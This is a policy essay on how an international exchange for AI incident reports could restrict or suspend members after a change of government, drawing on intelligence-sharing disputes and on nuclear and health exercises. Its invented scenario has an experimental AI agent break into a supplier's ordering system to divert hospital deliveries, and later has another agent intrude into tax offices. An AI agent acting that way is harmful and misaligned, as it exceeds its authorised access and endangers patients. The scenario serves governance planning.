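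Three other bodies had procedures that an AI exchange could borrow. The board of CENTR (2022), an association of European internet domain registries, suspended the Russian registry on 1 March to "safeguard trust". The suspended registry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ (2022), said that Russian web addresses would keep working and that all CENTR's members would assess the decision on 16 March. The board could therefore act immediately and leave the final decision to the members.

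CEPT, which coordinates European postal and telecommunications policy, held a written vote before suspending Russia and Belarus. QRZ.BY's *Suspension of the Russian Federation and Belarus from CEPT Membership* (2022) reproduces the result, which was 34 members in favour of an indefinite suspension and one abstention. Readmission requires a two-thirds majority, according to Access Partnership's *CEPT Suspends Membership of Russian Federation and Belarus* (2022).

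The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, did not suspend Russia until February 2023. The State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine notes that Russia still had to meet the task force's standards while suspended. The task force would consider at every plenary meeting whether to lift or change the restrictions, according to Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*.

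A member can also lose access because of the laws of the country where an association is based. In 2019 FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended the Chinese company Huawei on legal advice after a change in American export rules (FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) explains that nobody was sure whether shared security information counted as a restricted technology export. An AI exchange should get a written answer to that question from its host government before it opens.

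### A week without American intelligence

The United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy argued on television in the Oval Office. CIA director John Ratcliffe publicly confirmed the pause and predicted it would "go away". Its extent is uncertain. Cyprus Mail's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) quotes one unnamed source who said "everything" had stopped, including data for targeting Russian forces, and another who said the cut was partial.

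Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, said Trump would consider restoring help if the two sides arranged peace talks and took unspecified steps to build confidence. Michigan Public (2025) reported that at talks in Jeddah on 11 March, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire and the United States promised to resume sharing intelligence. The next day Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that the pause had ended at the president's direction (Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*, 2025).

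These conditions were unrelated to how Ukraine handled American secrets. The United States used the pause to pressure a dependent partner, and this appears to have worked quickly. Any procedure that lets a state withhold its own material also lets it withhold that material to pressure a partner.

### Dutch and British caution towards Washington

Dutch intelligence services were still sharing data with the United States in April 2025 despite former officials' concerns, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October, the heads of the civilian and military services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, had told a newspaper that they had become more selective about what they shared. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) links their caution to what they described as Trump's increasingly autocratic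 course.

The two directors decide case by case. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, told Gabbard in a letter that the reduction included intelligence on Russia. They quoted Akerboom's warning to be "very alert to the politicization of our intelligence and the violation of human rights".

Nobody has announced an end to the Dutch restrictions, but the relationship has continued. Reesink said in April 2026 that the relationship was still strong and that Europe needed "to stand on its own two feet" (Anthony Deutsch, Reuters). The civilian service, AIVD (2026), wrote in its annual report that it had intensified work with European partners so much in 2025 that the change could be called a tipping point.

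The British case rests on unnamed sources cited by CNN, which reported on 11 November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. The same sources said that Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reprinting CNN). Britain declined to comment on intelligence matters and called the United States its closest ally (Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025)).

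Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes* (2025) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nothing had changed that impeded Washington's ability to act, and that Britain had not raised concerns with him directly. The reported cutoff and Rubio's statement could both be true, since the United States could lose some British intelligence and still have enough to act on. It is not publicly known who in London made the decision or whether sharing has resumed.

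Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) argues that states had a legal duty to stop supporting the strikes. If so, a government must sometimes withhold information because of how the recipient will use it, even if the recipient keeps secrets well. Canada's reported approach, which restricts one use and continues the partnership, is the narrowest response among these cases.

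### Hungary before and after its election

Hungary's partners suspected for years that Viktor Orbán's government was passing information to Russia. Lithuania's former foreign minister Gabrielius Landsbergis said he was warned in 2024 to limit what he shared with the Hungarians, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Politico* (2026). In March 2026 unnamed diplomats said the EU was limiting the confidential material it shared with Hungary and that leaders were meeting in smaller groups. Aravot's *EU limits sensitive data sharing with Hungary over Russia leak fears* (2026) adds that the EU planned no formal response because it might affect the Hungarian election on 12 April.

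Hungary's government rejected the accusations (The European Conservative, *Hungary Rejects EU Claims of Information Leaked to Russia*, 2026), and Orbán ordered an investigation into wiretapping (Hallam, *EU reacts to 'concerning' report of Hungarian leak to Russia*, 2026). Journalists then published recordings of calls between the Hungarian and Russian foreign ministers, Péter Szijjártó and Sergei Lavrov. The European Commission responded that Szijjártó had already been warned about confidentiality (European Pravda, *EU says it urged Hungary's Szijjártó not to disclose confidential discussions*, 2026). Roonemaa, Ber and colleagues (2026) report that in one recording Szijjártó offered to send Lavrov EU documents through Hungary's embassy in Moscow, which is much stronger evidence than the earlier suspicions.

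After Orbán lost the election, his successor, Péter Magyar, dismissed the heads of all four main security agencies, effective 13 June (XpatLoop's *Hungary's National Security Leadership Swept Away in Major Government Shake-Up* (2026)). The investigative outlet VSquare describes the changes as an attempt to rebuild trust at home and among allies. The new intelligence chief, Péter Buda, told VSquare he wanted to take politics out of the services. By September the government was also recalling staff from abroad and taking a harder line on Russia, according to Daily News Hungary's *Ungarische Geheimdienste stehen vor einer umfassenden Umstrukturierung* (2026).

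*Hungary’s New Government is 'All in on NATO'* (West, 2026) reports that the new defence minister told an audience in August that "Hungary is back". Hungary's allies have not publicly confirmed that they have resumed full sharing. They have a reason to wait, because a new minister needs longer to find out who in the ministry was helping Russia than to change policy.

### A graduated procedure

An AI exchange could combine the better parts of these cases in five steps. The deadlines and majorities are suggestions.

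| Step | Grounds | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A missed monthly return, a sharp fall in the share of victims' incidents that the government also reports, or an agreed check that has stopped | The exchange's staff | Nothing yet; the member has 14 days to explain and can ask for help |
| Urgent hold | An originator fears for its own material | That originator alone | It stops sending the material for 30 days and closes any queries on it |
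| Reduced access | The member has withheld reports, refused checks or broken a restriction on use | Two-thirds of the other members | It loses test methods and details of unpatched flaws, then evaluation findings |
| Suspension | The member has deliberately disclosed restricted material or used it against the sender | Two-thirds of the other members | It receives only urgent safety warnings |
| Return | The member has fixed the fault | The restriction ends unless two-thirds of the others renew it every four months | Access comes back in stages, short-lived material first |

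**Inquiry.** A phone call should be enough to settle most inquiries. The members should restrict an understaffed office's access only if the office can no longer keep their material safe.

**Urgent hold.** Originator control already lets a state refuse to pass on its own material, so this step mainly adds a record. The originator tells the duty desk what it is holding back and why. After 30 days it must either resume sharing or explain to the other members why it has not. They still cannot force it to send a test set, but they can see whether it is protecting a secret or, as in the Ukrainian case, seeking a concession. A hold must not cover the incident reports and warnings that members have a duty to send.

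The other members should decide together whether to restrict a member's access. The member concerned should see the evidence and answer it, but not vote. In an exchange of ten, six of the other nine would have to agree. If all nine had to agree, a single ally could protect a member indefinitely. The EU has this problem. It can suspend a country's voting rights only if all the others first agree that the country has seriously breached EU values, and Hungary and Poland long promised to shield each other. A secret ballot would make it harder for a powerful member to punish those who voted against it.

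Every member should keep receiving urgent safety warnings, even during a suspension. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, the warning would identify the model, the signs of an intrusion and the settings that block it, but leave out sources and working attack code. Such a warning would be safe enough to send to a rival government, so a suspended member could do little harm with it. Patients in the suspended country had no part in any leak, and a hospital that stays infected may infect others abroad. The closest precedent is the American promise to New Zealand.

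A suspended member should still have to report incidents, just as Russia still has obligations under the money-laundering rules despite its suspension. The other members should have to keep warning it even if it stops reporting, because once they treat warnings as a reward, every member has to wonder whether it will get the next one.

The conditions for restoring a member's access should concern the fault that led to the restriction. A member that stopped reporting could regain access by filing complete reports for three months. One that leaked information could do so by removing the people responsible, accounting for its copies and accepting a security review like the one Austria had. No member would have to change its foreign policy or tax law.

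If restrictions end automatically, a partner can regain access more easily than under CEPT's rule, which lets a third of the members block a return. Four tired or frightened governments could restore access too early, but each originator could still withhold its most sensitive material until it was satisfied.

### Testing the grounds

A new government's ideology is an unreliable guide to whether it will protect shared information. Members will be tempted to rely on it anyway, because they know it on election night and evidence may take years. Judging by ideology would have correctly identified the Hungarian government as a risk, but it would have missed part of the problem in Austria. Austrian authorities have accused a former BVT officer of spying for Russia, and his superiors had suspended him in November 2017, before the Freedom Party took over the interior ministry. New Zealand's anti-nuclear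 policy was no indication of whether the country would leak its allies' information.

An example with invented numbers shows how often members could be wrong if they restrict access because they distrust a new government's ideology. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new governments will misuse the information they receive, and that members distrust the ideology of 25 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. Members would then restrict 215 governments, 190 of them wrongly.

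Now suppose the members wait until they trace a leak to a government's own copy. That might happen with 15 of the 50 governments that are misusing material, and with about 10 of the other 950 because hackers stole the material. The members would restrict only 25 governments, 15 of them rightly, but would miss the 35 whose misuse left no trace. Because waiting for evidence misses these cases, members should limit in advance how much long-lived material anyone receives. Even after tracing a leak, they should investigate before voting, since ten of the 25 governments were victims of theft.

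Ideology is also easy to abuse as a ground for restricting access, because a majority of partners could describe any government they dislike as extreme. An exchange that has angered one side of a country's politics will be in trouble when that side wins.

Grounds based on observable events need careful wording too. The dismissal of officials was a warning sign in Washington, where DutchNews noted that Trump had removed people for lacking loyalty, but in Budapest the dismissal of four agency heads was part of the repair. The ground for action should therefore be that an agreed check has stopped, for example because a government dismissed the official who sealed companies' logs and gave nobody else the job. If a successor does the work, the members have nothing to investigate.

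A missed report is easy to observe but shows only that something is wrong. A proven leak is more serious, though the proof may come from a journalist or an intercepted call that a government can't show to the other governments. That government could place an urgent hold on its own material, but the exchange shouldn't suspend a member on evidence that the voting members haven't seen.

### When the doubtful partner hosts the developers

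The procedure works best against a member that the others can do without. The United States hosts most frontier developers outside China, so its partners have more to lose from a dispute than it does. Ukraine could not quickly replace what it lost when the American pause began. The Belfer Center (2025) wrote that the episode sent "shockwaves" through national security circles, and asked whether other countries could fill the gap if it happened again.

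A member deciding whether to withhold an item from such a partner has to weigh five quantities. Let p be the chance that the partner misuses the item and H the harm that would do. Let B be the benefit to the sender if the partner has the item, r the chance that the partner retaliates by stopping its own reports, and V the value of those reports. Withholding makes sense when

pH > B + rV

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous test set has p = 0.05, H = 200 and B = 1, so pH is 10. If American reports are worth 300 and a quiet hold carries a 1 per cent risk of retaliation, the right side is 4, and the sender should withhold. If a formal vote raises the risk to 5 per cent, the right side is 16, and the vote does more harm than good. For a small member whose reports are worth 10, the right side would be only 1.5 with the same vote.

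The members would therefore have good reason to vote against Kenya but use a quiet hold against the United States for the same conduct. The Dutch did roughly this, and the United States did not visibly retaliate, though the Netherlands gave up any chance of a common position. Equal rules on paper will not remove the temptation to treat partners differently. Members can only weaken it by reducing r, mainly by keeping the steps small and technical, and by reducing V, by finding other ways to get the information.

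Direct reports from companies reduce V the most, unless the US government bans them. Institutes can also test released models themselves, without anyone's permission if the model is on sale. A government that finds a dangerous flaw can report it straight to the developer instead of to the US government. The US government could still demand the report from the company, but fewer officials would see it by default.

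Meanwhile, the other members should keep accepting everything the partner sends, even though they trust it less with their secrets. They should check its findings, because a government that misuses what it receives may also tone down what it sends. Members should also build up other partnerships without waiting for a break, as the AIVD did in Europe while still working with the Americans.

### Whether planning for distrust creates it

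Some governments will object that a suspension procedure encourages an exchange's members to look for traitors. Some evidence supports this objection, since governments have been less likely to sign environmental agreements that allow sanctions. Officials may also write more guarded reports if they expect someone to count their mistakes.

Partners lose trust in each other whether or not they have a procedure for restricting access. In Hungary's case, European leaders met in smaller groups, so Hungary could not see or answer the evidence against it. The approaching election then made any formal step look like interference. An inquiry that started automatically after a missed return or a documented leak would have been easier to defend, because nobody would have chosen when to start it. Kaspersky's complaint suggests that a formal suspension also causes offence, so written rules won't prevent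 resentment. They can lessen it, but it is unclear from these cases by how much.

Members can make the procedure less insulting by making its first step routine. After every change of government, and at least once a year, the exchange's staff could ask each member who now runs the focal point, who can see restricted material, and whether the agreed checks still work. Popular and unpopular new governments would fill in the same form. If the answers were satisfactory, no vote would be needed.

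## Testing the design against a change of government

Nuclear and health agencies run exercises in which real offices respond to an invented emergency. These help members find out whether the person running a focal point would answer a call at 3 a.m., and what the other members would do if nobody answered. Members can't learn either from a form that records who runs the focal point.

### What nuclear and health agencies rehearse

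The IAEA's ConvEx exercises test the conventions on notification and assistance that governments adopted after Chernobyl. ConvEx-1 checks whether a country's contact point answers a message. ConvEx-2 rehearses one part of the response, such as forecasting how an accident will develop or informing the public. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise, held every three to five years around a host country's national exercise. IAEA (2025) counts thirteen exercises across the three levels in about a year.

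The simplest test, sending contact points a message to confirm, has the most worrying result. The IAEA reports that only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51 per cent in 2023. At that rate, three or four members of an eight-member exchange would reply, even if no government had turned hostile.

The latest ConvEx-3, in June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part in the 36-hour exercise, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). They had to exchange information, decide how to protect people and deal with a simulated social media storm. The script also included cyber threats. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures with each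 other, and foreign teams practised measuring radiation from the air and on the ground.

The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) gives the timing of each message in an earlier exercise. In the scenario, terrorists set off a dirty bomb, an explosive packed with radioactive material, in the Moroccan port of Tangier Med, and later another in Marrakech. Fifty-eight countries besides Morocco took part. The organisers kept the starting time secret so that participants could test how quickly they got their emergency teams working.

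Morocco's first report reached the IAEA 80 minutes after the explosion, 20 minutes later than planned, and other countries could not read it for another 26 minutes. Later messages were often slower. One press release took 206 minutes to appear. The terrorists' threat of further attacks arrived by email at 16:16, but the IAEA did not post it on the shared website until 18:29. Morocco reported the second explosion that evening. The Moroccan team that wrote to the IAEA struggled with translation, review and approval, and was at times overwhelmed. Email and telephone calls helped, but they made the information harder to track and keep secure.

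The exercise also showed that Europol, the EU's police agency, could receive information from the IAEA but could not send it anything non-public, because the two had no cooperation agreement. Similar exercises would help the members of an AI exchange find missing agreements before they need them.

Participants evaluated their own performance, and only 17 of the 26 evaluations graded the exercise's objectives. Most grades were "satisfactory" or "excellent", though three evaluators found the arrangements for international assistance unsatisfactory. The recorded times are better evidence than the grades, because they show delays even if nobody admits to a failure.

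The WHO began its own series, Exercise Polaris, in April 2025. The first exercise involved more than 15 countries and an invented virus, according to the Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, with an invented bacterium. More than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas practised activating their emergency teams, finding extra staff and sharing intelligence across borders, according to the WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). Malaysia, for example, simulated a shortage of clinical and laboratory workers, and Brunei tested disease surveillance linked to its airport. The WHO planned an after-action report. Its first account quotes officials on what they learned but gives no scores or response times.

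### The missing uncooperative government

None of these published accounts describes a member that refuses to cooperate. In Polaris II, the outbreak had already reached 27 countries and the WHO had declared an international emergency, so the players apparently never had to decide whether to report it. The exercise also tested only countries that chose to take part. PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname as the participants from the Americas, but not the United States, which had left the WHO three months earlier.

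The rules of the nuclear exercise practically prevent the country where the accident happens from refusing to share information. In 2013, a government that wanted to host the exercise had to guarantee that it would exchange information with the IAEA throughout. The closest the Moroccan script came to a refusal was a plan for ports to turn ships away for fear of radiation.

The IAEA has an understandable reason to avoid the subject, because it depends on countries volunteering to host its exercises. In July 2010 it first invited countries to host that exercise, and it later asked those with nuclear power to reconsider, but only Morocco offered. Few governments would volunteer to spend a year preparing for an exercise in which they play the wrongdoer.

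These exercises can therefore identify a partner that is less able to report, but not one that is less willing. An AI exchange could fill this gap fairly easily by choosing one member at random each year to play an unwilling partner. That member's officials would stop answering, skip their monthly return and demand the exchange's files, while the other members tried to cope. Choosing at random would avoid implying that anyone suspected the member. An afternoon would be enough to test whether staff can close the member's access and start a backup office.

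### A fictional case: the exchange and its two designs

The countries and numbers in this example are invented. An AI exchange has eight members. One of them, Arden, is home to several frontier developers. The exchange normally receives 20 reports a month, 10 of them about AI systems from Arden.

It also handles more sensitive material. The other seven members have contributed 200 restricted records: 130 evaluation findings, 40 test methods, detailed accounts of 20 unpatched flaws and 10 full test sets. The total excludes warnings because the members would send those even to a rival.

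The members could have set up the exchange in two ways. In the single-host design, one office in a country called Estria sends every member a copy of everything. Companies report only to their own government, and countries cannot be partial members.

The distributed design has offices in Estria and two other countries, but not in Arden. Members query each other's most sensitive records instead of keeping copies, and material is released in tiers. Companies, researchers and victims can report directly, and every member gets urgent warnings, whatever its status.

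To keep the comparison fair, both designs have a 24-hour duty desk, require companies to send a short first notice, and let two-thirds of the other members (five of the seven) restrict a member's access.

### Days 1 to 3: the incident

On the first morning, a developer in Arden tells an experimental agent to find savings in the trade in medical supplies. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's ordering system and redirects deliveries meant for hospitals in three member countries, Belmar, Corvia and Dunmore. The developer notices after six hours and switches the agent off, but the altered orders remain in the system. By hour 10 the developer has written a short notice.

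In the single-host design, the notice goes to Arden's AI institute. The institute treats it like any other government document for foreign readers, and approval takes 48 hours. Estria receives it at hour 58 and warns the members at hour 60. By then a pharmacist in Belmar has spent a day looking for missing insulin, thinking the wholesaler made a mistake.

In the distributed design, the developer sends the same notice to the duty desk and Arden's institute simultaneously. Arden's focal point confirms it at hour 13, and the warning goes out at hour 14. Most of the hospitals correct their orders before a delivery is due.

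The 46-hour difference comes entirely from the approval process. If Arden's institute could approve a notice in two hours, the single-host exchange would also send its warning at hour 14. When a government is cooperative and efficient, direct reporting saves little time.

### Day 15: a new government in Arden

Arden's new government takes office on day 15. It believes the incident reports have damaged the country's most valuable companies, so it orders the institute to stop reporting and asks the exchange for everything it holds.

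In the single-host design, the new government hardly needs to ask for the restricted records. All 200 are already on the institute's servers, where the new ministers can read them. As a full member, Arden also continues to receive whatever the other members send.

In the distributed design, the duty desk refuses the request. Four members place urgent holds on their own material that afternoon and close Arden's queries. The government has also asked who reported Arden's companies, and the three offices refuse to open the record of senders. But the new ministers still find some restricted material at the institute:

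- Sixty evaluation findings. The institute had copies of the latest 50, and ten older ones had survived in mailboxes and backups after their deletion date.
- Notes on five test methods. Staff had read the methods on other members' servers and written down what they needed.
- Full details of three unpatched flaws. These were in software made in Arden, so the members that found them had sent everything needed to fix them.

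Of the 68 records, only the five methods are likely to stay dangerous for years, compared with 50 methods and test sets in the single-host design. The access logs show which methods Arden's staff opened, but not what they wrote down.

### Six months without Arden's reports

Under the single-host rules, the other members can only expel Arden or leave its access unchanged. Expulsion would cut Arden's hospitals off from warnings and end any hope of hearing about its companies' systems again, so only two of the seven vote for it. The rest protect themselves by withholding information, and now hold back four of the ten monthly reports that don't involve Arden's systems. Another ten incidents a month do involve Arden's systems, and victims' governments still report two of them.

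Over six months, the single-host exchange loses 48 reports about Arden's systems (8 a month) and 24 about others (4 a month). That is 72 of the 120 it would normally have received, and a third of the lost reports would have come from members that are still cooperating.

In the distributed design, an inquiry opens on day 31 because Arden hasn't filed its monthly return. The government doesn't explain within 14 days, and on day 50 the members vote five to two to reduce its access. The two votes against come from countries whose banks depend on Arden's models. One more vote against would have blocked the decision and left only the individual holds in place.

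The other members can withhold material from Arden alone, so they keep reporting to the exchange as before. For two months Arden's companies also report directly, and together with victims and researchers they supply eight of the ten monthly reports about Arden's systems. On day 75, Arden prohibits companies from reporting to foreigners. Victims and researchers still send four reports a month, so the exchange loses two reports a month for two months and six a month for the next four, a total of 28 in six months.

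On day 100, another agent from Arden gets into tax offices in Corvia and Dunmore. Its developer now says nothing. In the single-host design, Corvia's government investigates before it reports, and Dunmore gets a warning after nine days (216 hours). In the distributed design, a contractor at Corvia's tax office reports the intrusion at hour 14. The duty desk gives Arden's focal point the usual 24 hours to reply, gets no answer, and sends an unverified warning at hour 40.

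| Result | Single host | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted records exposed on day 15 | 200 | 68 |
| Hours until the affected members have a warning, before the change of government | 60 | 14 |
| The same, on day 100 | 216 | 40 |
| Reports lost over six months, out of 120 | 72 | 28 |
| Yearly staff cost | $1.02 million | $3.06 million |

The costs assume $170,000 a year for each employee. The single host needs six people for its duty desk. The distributed exchange needs the same six, plus four more across its two other offices, three to check direct reports, and one to follow up monthly returns and review access. Each of the eight members also needs someone half-time to run its query server, which brings the total to the equivalent of 18 full-time employees.

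If the members split the cost equally, each pays about $380,000 a year instead of $130,000. That is little for a government with a large AI institute but could be a lot for one with a small institute. If Arden is the only member whose departure would do this much damage, and a change like this happens there about once in ten years, the members together spend an extra $20 million for each such change. Between changes, they get faster warnings only if Arden's institute is slow.

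### Where the distributed design still fails

Arden's ban on direct reports accounts for 24 of the exchange's 28 missing reports. The members can threaten to close their markets to companies that obey the ban, but their own hospitals and banks use those companies' models. The reports that still arrive cover only what victims and researchers can see, so the exchange won't learn about the agent if nobody at the tax office notices it.

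Direct reporting also creates a danger that the single-host design doesn't have. If only one team at a company knew about an incident, Arden can work out who reported it without opening the record of senders. Members could offer to help such people leave the country, but many would still reasonably choose not to report.

Arden could also press the host countries to close their offices. If two of them gave in, the remaining office could still send warnings, but it couldn't open the record of senders on its own to ask a hospital a question.

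One of the failures is easy to repair. On day 100, the duty desk waited 24 hours for a government that had said it wouldn't answer. The members could agree to skip the wait for any government that has stopped reporting, and the unverified warning would then go out at hour 16. An exercise could reveal mistakes like this before a real incident.

The case is also a rather easy test of the distributed design, because Arden's government announces what it is doing. If it had instead kept signing its monthly returns, asked for nothing unusual and quietly left out half of its incidents, no member would have placed a hold on day 15. The comparison with victims' reports might have revealed the omissions after some months, but by then Arden would have read everything in its tier and queried the rest. The design's tiers and deletion dates would still have limited what Arden could copy before anyone noticed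 a problem, but its holds and votes would not have protected the members until then.

The size of every difference in the table depends on invented inputs. The exposure result depends on them least, since a government can't read a file that its institute never received. The number of lost reports is much less certain, because nobody knows how many companies would report directly against their government's wishes, even before a ban.

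### What an auditor could measure each year

Exercises test the system on only a few days a year. During the rest of the year, an auditor from outside the host countries could collect a few figures and publish them for each member by name. Governments already accept something similar in nuclear safety. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the latest review meeting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety notes that members left 79 of 5,481 written questions unanswered, and names Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia as the three countries that answered none of theirs.

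The auditor should record the source of each report as well as the total number. The IAEA learned of 178 actual or suspected nuclear and radiological events in 2024 from authorities, earthquake alerts and the media, but its annual review doesn't break down the total by source. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether governments are becoming more or less forthcoming.

Six measures would cover most of the weaknesses in the fictional case:

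- The time each focal point takes to acknowledge an unannounced test message, including one sent at night and one on a public holiday.
- The share of incidents that the exchange first learned of from outside the responsible government, and how many of those the government later reported too.
- The number of overdue nil returns, and how many days late each one is.
- The largest funder's share of the core budget, and how many months the duty desk could run without it.
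- The share of reports that depends on the largest single source, whether a company or a government, and how many of those would still arrive by another route. In the fictional case, half of all reports concerned Arden's systems, and only four in ten of those survived the ban.
- The number of restricted records that each member still holds after their deletion date, from a search of its mailboxes and backups as well as its official registry.
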